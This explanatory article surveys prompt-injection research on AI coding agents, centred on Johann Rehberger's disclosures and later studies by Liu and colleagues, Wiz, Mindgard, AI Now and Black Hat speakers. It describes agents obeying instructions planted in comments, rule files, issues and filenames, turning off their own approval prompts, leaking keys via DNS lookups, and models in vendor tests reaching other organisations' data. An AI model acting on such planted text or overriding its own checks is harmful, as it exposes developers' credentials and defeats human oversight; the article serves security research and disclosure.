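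Johann Rehberger says on Embrace The Red that he first reported on 22 February 2024, almost 18 months before the Jules post, that Gemini models follow instructions hidden in invisible text. Google passed that report to its product team.

In the meantime, Google had let users assign GitHub issues to Jules with a tag and had taken the product out of beta. Rehberger had complained in his announcement that some vendors were adding risky features instead of fixing known flaws, and Google's handling of Jules fits that description. Google did lengthen the wait before Jules approved its own plan. Embrace The Red gives the original wait as 30 seconds, but the next day's post gives it as 20.

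Windsurf had not fixed its data leaks when Rehberger published in August, and Google's Antigravity, built on Windsurf's code, had the same leaks in November. According to a summary of his post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger found five vulnerabilities in Antigravity, including remote code execution, all of which Windsurf had known about for months and he had made public in August. He also wrote that Antigravity's users could turn off individual MCP tools but had no safe way to use the dangerous ones. He had made the same complaint about Windsurf.

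OpenAI responded to Rehberger's report on Codex by closing it. The company could argue that users who chose the optional list of domains had accepted the risk.

### What made reporting difficult

Rehberger used GitHub's private reporting form for both OpenHands and Cline. The form keeps a flaw secret while the developers work on it, but outsiders can't see when a report is being ignored. At both projects, the reports got a reaction only after a public ticket pointed out that they were unread. In the Cline ticket, Rehberger was careful not to describe the flaw and said only that nobody was looking at the reports.

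Rehberger first had trouble finding out where to send his reports to Amazon. He used an email address from the GitHub project, and after some correspondence Amazon told him to submit through HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive vulnerability reports. Amazon's programme there did not cover its AI products, so he waited a few more days until Amazon added them. This delay was short compared with the months-long delays at other companies.

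Amazon also paid nothing for the work. Many companies reward people who report flaws through bug bounty programmes, but AWS had no public one. Rehberger tested products in his spare time and paid for his own access to Devin. Researchers who need the income have a reason to look at other kinds of software, and a product that gets few reports may be poorly tested rather than secure.

Vendors often fixed flaws without telling users. This matters less for cloud agents, because the vendor runs the software and can fix it for everyone at once. But a local agent is fixed only when the user's copy is updated. In October, AWS was still telling customers to restart the plugin or upgrade to get the July versions, which suggests that some did not yet have them.

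A notice also helps people who have already updated, because a patch does not secure a key that has been stolen. Someone who had used Amazon Q on an unfamiliar project in June 2025 might have wanted to replace the keys stored with the code. Until Rehberger's post in August, they had no public warning that Amazon Q could have sent those keys to a stranger.

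## Whether independent and later tests found the same flaws

Rehberger chose the products, wrote the attacks and judged the results himself. For most demonstrations he did not report how many attempts failed, and none of his posts describes a real victim.

A single successful attack can show that a flaw exists. When a planted comment made Copilot turn off its own approval prompts, it showed that nothing protected the settings file, even if other attempts failed. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Cursor and Sourcegraph all changed their products after Johann Rehberger reported flaws to them, which confirms many of his findings. But the series cannot show how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary developer, how many untested agents have the same flaws, or whether criminals were exploiting them.

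### Other researchers in 2025

Several researchers independently found some of the same flaws. Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk both found that Copilot could edit its own settings. Willison noted in his review of the series that Elad Beber had independently reported the folder flaw in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server. AWS thanked HiddenLayer and MaccariTA alongside Embrace the Red for reports on its products. These flaws, at least, did not depend on anything peculiar to Rehberger's setup. So much overlap within a few months also suggests that the flaws were easy to find, and attackers could have looked for them too.

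Trail of Bits was testing agents at around the same time. In three products, it found the same class of flaw as in Amazon Q Developer, a pre-approved command with a harmful option. One vendor had pre-approved the program that runs a project's tests, which had an option that could start any other program. The firm says its bugs were similar to Rehberger's but in different products, and it acknowledges that his post on Amazon Q came first. It also gives no success rates.

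Mindgard tested Cline in August 2025, the month Rehberger published his post on it, and found flaws he had not described. It ran Cline on default settings with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sonic, a free model Cline had just released. One flaw leaked the first line of a project's secrets file through a DNS lookup, a method Rehberger had used against Amazon Q. His attack on Cline had extracted data through images, so blocking images would not have been enough to protect Cline's users.

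Mindgard also found that Cline let the model itself decide which commands needed approval, whereas Claude Code and Amazon Q used lists written by their developers. With the default settings, Cline ran any command the model labelled safe. The model's instructions required it to ask before network operations, yet it labelled `ping` as safe. Mindgard then showed that a rules file in the project could make the model label even a dangerous command as safe. Rehberger had warned Cognition against this design, in which approval depends on the judgement of the model the attacker is trying to control.

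### Measured success rates

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding agents follow malicious instructions planted in rule files, which tell an agent how to write code for a project and which developers often copy from the internet. They wrote 314 instructions, each asking for a harmful action, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account. They took the actions from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. They put each instruction in a rule file, and a script asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot to tidy up a project according to the rules and recorded the commands the agent ran.

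With Cursor choosing the model itself, 67% to 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers used one of the five projects to compare models and editors:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the editor | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini, which does not affect the comparison. An attack counted as a success if the agent ran the intended command, even if the command did not finish. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand. They found that the script had classified 99% correctly and that about nine in ten successful attacks had run to completion.

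These rates apply to agents with auto-approval turned on for everything. They measure how often the models obeyed, not how hard it was to get past an approval prompt. Rehberger's Copilot attack shows one way past that prompt, because it turned on the same kind of setting that Liu and colleagues had turned on in advance. They tested versions released before Microsoft's August fix.

The attacks in the series may succeed less often than these rates suggest. Agents are meant to take instructions from rule files, and the user had told the agent to follow them, but neither applies to a comment in a source file. The researchers also ran each test only once and used models from May 2025. On the other hand, they wrote plain instructions, which a determined attacker would disguise. In a smaller experiment with 20 attacks, some changes to the wording around the malicious instruction cut the number of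 successes from 15 to none or one. Changing the user's request made little difference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the rule file almost twice as often in Cursor as in Copilot. With 314 attempts in each editor, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The software around the model evidently affects how often it obeys, even when no approval is required, perhaps because each editor presents the file to the model differently.

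Liu and colleagues also tested whether stopping the agent from running commands directly would prevent the harm. They asked it to write the harmful command into the project's own code instead. In 88% of 314 tests, the resulting code contained the command, which would run the next time the developer started the program. No approval prompt for the agent's commands would appear then, because the developer would be running the program.

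A newer benchmark attacks agents through GitHub issues, as Rehberger had done with Devin and Jules. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's Codex, describes how three researchers at Concordia University turned six issues from two open-source projects into 696 malicious variants. The article's headline gives a success rate of 79% but links it to attacks on the agent's file of standing instructions, so it may not be the average for all the variants.

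In an earlier post, Vaughan (2026) reported that approval gates and markers labelling outside text "contributed nothing" in any of the three agents tested, and concluded that safety depended entirely on the model. An approval gate can help only if it appears before the harmful action and someone is there to refuse, so this result depends partly on how the testers configured the agents. It should also be read alongside the test Anthropic commissioned, in which all 720 attempts on newer Claude models failed. Each success rate applies to one combination of model, software and attack text, and none of these figures measures the risk to developers in general.

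### Amazon's products again

In April 2026, the security firm Wiz found that Amazon Q Developer started any MCP server listed in a project's settings file without asking the developer. The server received all of the developer's environment variables, which often include cloud credentials, according to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*. In Wiz's test, a downloaded project captured the developer's active AWS login as soon as the developer opened the folder and activated Amazon Q.

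The flaw Wiz found differs from the ones Rehberger found in the same product. His attacks required the model to follow planted text and misuse a command on its safe list. Wiz's attack did not depend on the model's behavior, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped it. Wiz lists similar flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, along with two older ones, from 2020 and 2021, in VS Code and an extension for managing JavaScript packages. Coding agents inherited this weakness from editors, and MCP added another way to exploit it.

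Wiz says the extension did not check whether the user trusted the folder, but Amazon says the attack works only if the user trusts the folder when prompted. Even if Amazon is right, developers who trusted a folder so they could work on it had not been told that Amazon Q would start a server program from it. Amazon fixed the flaw 22 days after Wiz reported it, and the extension now asks about each such server. The Hacker News (2026) calls the flaw part of a pattern and reports no known exploitation.

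The closest case of an old flaw returning is in Kiro. Rehberger had made the agent add an MCP server to a settings file in the project, and Kiro immediately started the server. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the same result with the settings file in the user's profile, which AWS had left unprotected while protecting other files. Kiro sometimes warned that the settings had changed and asked for approval, but it loaded the new settings whatever the user answered.

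Rehberger had advised AWS to keep sensitive settings in the user's profile, and Fishbein's result confirms that moving them there is not enough by itself. AWS's 2025 fix covered only Supervised mode, and at least some of Fishbein's tests used Autopilot, so part of the original flaw may have remained.

Fishbein reports that the attack worked within one or two attempts on Kiro's default settings, on both a Mac and a Linux machine. That is a small sample. In the demonstration, the user also asked Kiro to open a web page "and follow the instructions". A developer might well say this about an installation guide, but it gives the planted text more authority than a request to summarise the page would. The researchers reported the flaw in February 2026. AWS told them in April that the flaw was fixed, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130.

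AWS says version 0.11 fixed a related Kiro flaw that let the agent write to files that start programs. The same change may have fixed both flaws, although AWS assigned a CVE only to the related one. In December 2025, Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* had also reported a data leak that began with text in a file's name. Tenable had already used a file's name to attack Windsurf two months earlier.

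### Newer models and automated jobs

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tested whether agents could safely review code for security problems. Its researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up addresses on maps, and added a malicious program with documentation that made it look like one of the project's own tools. They then asked Claude Code or Codex to test the library's security. Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its equivalent, auto-review, both ran the program without asking for permission.

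Rehberger had used the same kind of attack on Devin and OpenHands, which ran a program that a web page recommended. The success of AI Now's version is harder to blame on careless default settings, because the vendors had designed the modes it targeted as safer alternatives to unrestricted access. The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 identified the added files as not belonging to geopy but ran the program anyway.

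The AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but does not count the failures, so its result cannot be compared with Anthropic's 720 failed attempts. The result does show that the main model and the reviewing model can both misjudge the same program. The brief is also advocacy, and urges the US government not to rush AI agents into defending critical infrastructure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies did not cover the attack, but the institute told both companies and published its example with a harmless program in place of the malicious one.

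Other tests targeted agents that run with no user present. In August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Elad Meged of the firm Novee Security showed how a single GitHub issue could compromise Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Codex in automated jobs. He attacked the vendors' own projects, with their default configurations. Arent writes in notes on the talk, titled *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, that he chose these targets so nobody could say the companies simply did not know how agents work.

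The results differed by vendor. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Meged could run programs through Claude Code's job and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Gemini CLI's limits on commands failed to stop a similar theft, and Google rated the flaw's severity 10, the maximum. In Codex, the attacker's text passed from one stage of a job to the next through an instruction file that the agent could edit.

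These attacks belong to the same class as the takeover of Cline's issue-sorting agent, which Khan found before Meged's talk. The Codex attack also resembles Rehberger's planted-memory demonstration on Windsurf, because a later session reads the text as trusted guidance. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the common weakness as a failure in how the software passes trust from one step to another. Companies that copied the default configurations may have the same flaws in their own projects.

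### Better defaults and the weakness of approval

Vendors have tightened many defaults since the series, including those that protect settings files in VS Code and Kiro. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended, even though the change could break users' existing jobs. Anthropic released several patches for Meged's findings and assigned a CVE. OpenAI closed Rehberger's 2025 report on Codex without making a change, but it later separated the stages of its own automated jobs and now documents the instruction file as untrusted.

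Sandboxes have also become more common on developers' own machines. By October 2025, Codex was using limits built into the operating system, and Claude Code and Windsurf supported containers. Trail of Bits pointed out that cloud agents already ran in sandboxes and argued that local agents should have the same protection.

Several of the later researchers doubt that approval prompts can ever be a strong boundary. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, collected cases in which the prompt appeared too late or not at all. In Claude Code, a project's configuration file could run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. Versions of Cursor before 2.3 ran certain commands without asking, even when the user's allowlist was empty. Vendors can fix these errors, but Liu and colleagues argue that the underlying problem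 will remain until agents can separate a developer's instructions from other text.

The AI Now Institute objects to the approval prompts themselves. It cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, and points out that an agent that needs constant supervision loses much of its purpose. People without security training may not recognise a dangerous command even if they read it. Anthropic's experiment, in which most developers approved such a command, supports this.

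The institute also distrusts sandboxes, because researchers have found flaws in Claude Code's and an attacker whose program is already running inside could look for more. In its own test, it did not try to escape from one. A sandbox with an occasional flaw still forces an attacker to find and exploit a second weakness, which Rehberger did not have to do in any of his demonstrations on local agents. The institute advises that nobody should let an agent read untrusted material while it can run arbitrary code. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of what developers buy coding agents for, including work on public projects.

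Fishbein takes a middle position. She accepts that planted text will sometimes control the model, and wants the platform to keep protecting the few actions that matter most "even when the model has been fully convinced" to do harm. Kiro currently has a protection of this kind, which blocks its agent from editing its permission files, and it burdens users far less than AI Now's rule.

### The normalisation of deviance

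Rehberger thinks the main danger is that people get used to the risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025) borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations come to treat departures from proper procedure as normal, a process that has been partly blamed for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rehberger applies the term to people gradually relying too much on the output of language models, which he considers unreliable and untrusted parts of any system. Each time a company skips a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, skipping it again seems more reasonable.

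Willison said the essay addressed his long-standing worry that nobody would act on prompt injection until it caused headline-grabbing economic harm. He had written in September 2022 that some systems perhaps should not exist until someone found a robust solution, and he commented on the August series that "we built them anyway". Trail of Bits also thinks vendors have neglected security partly because neglect has not yet cost them money. In August 2026 the software writer Martin Fowler adopted Rehberger's phrase, writing in *Fragments* that no big disaster had occurred yet and asking when AI's Challenger moment would come.

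Fowler was responding to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained access to other organisations' data. Those incidents arose from the companies' own tests of their models' hacking abilities. They support the complaint that companies contain agents poorly, but they provide little evidence about text planted by outsiders.

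Vendors disagree most directly. Brennan's comparison with installing an unknown package and AWS's point that a developer has to open the malicious file both imply that users are accepting an ordinary risk of software development. A year without a disaster is consistent with both this view and Rehberger's, since NASA also had many successful flights before the Challenger accident.

Some harm has occurred since then. The attack on Cline's release process probably began with planted text, though it did little damage. Liu and colleagues cite a study by the security firm Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 agent skills from public collections. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. In another case, the developer of a Java testing tool added hidden instructions telling agents to delete tests and code. According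 to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected and stopped these instructions, but other agents did not.

These cases show that people now use planted text against agents outside the laboratory, but not how many developers have lost anything to it. Official records list no known exploitation of the Amazon Q flaw that Wiz found or of the Kiro flaw that AWS announced in June 2026, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed. A key stolen through a DNS lookup leaves little trace on the computer, and an owner who later finds it misused may never connect the theft with an agent that read a file containing planted text.
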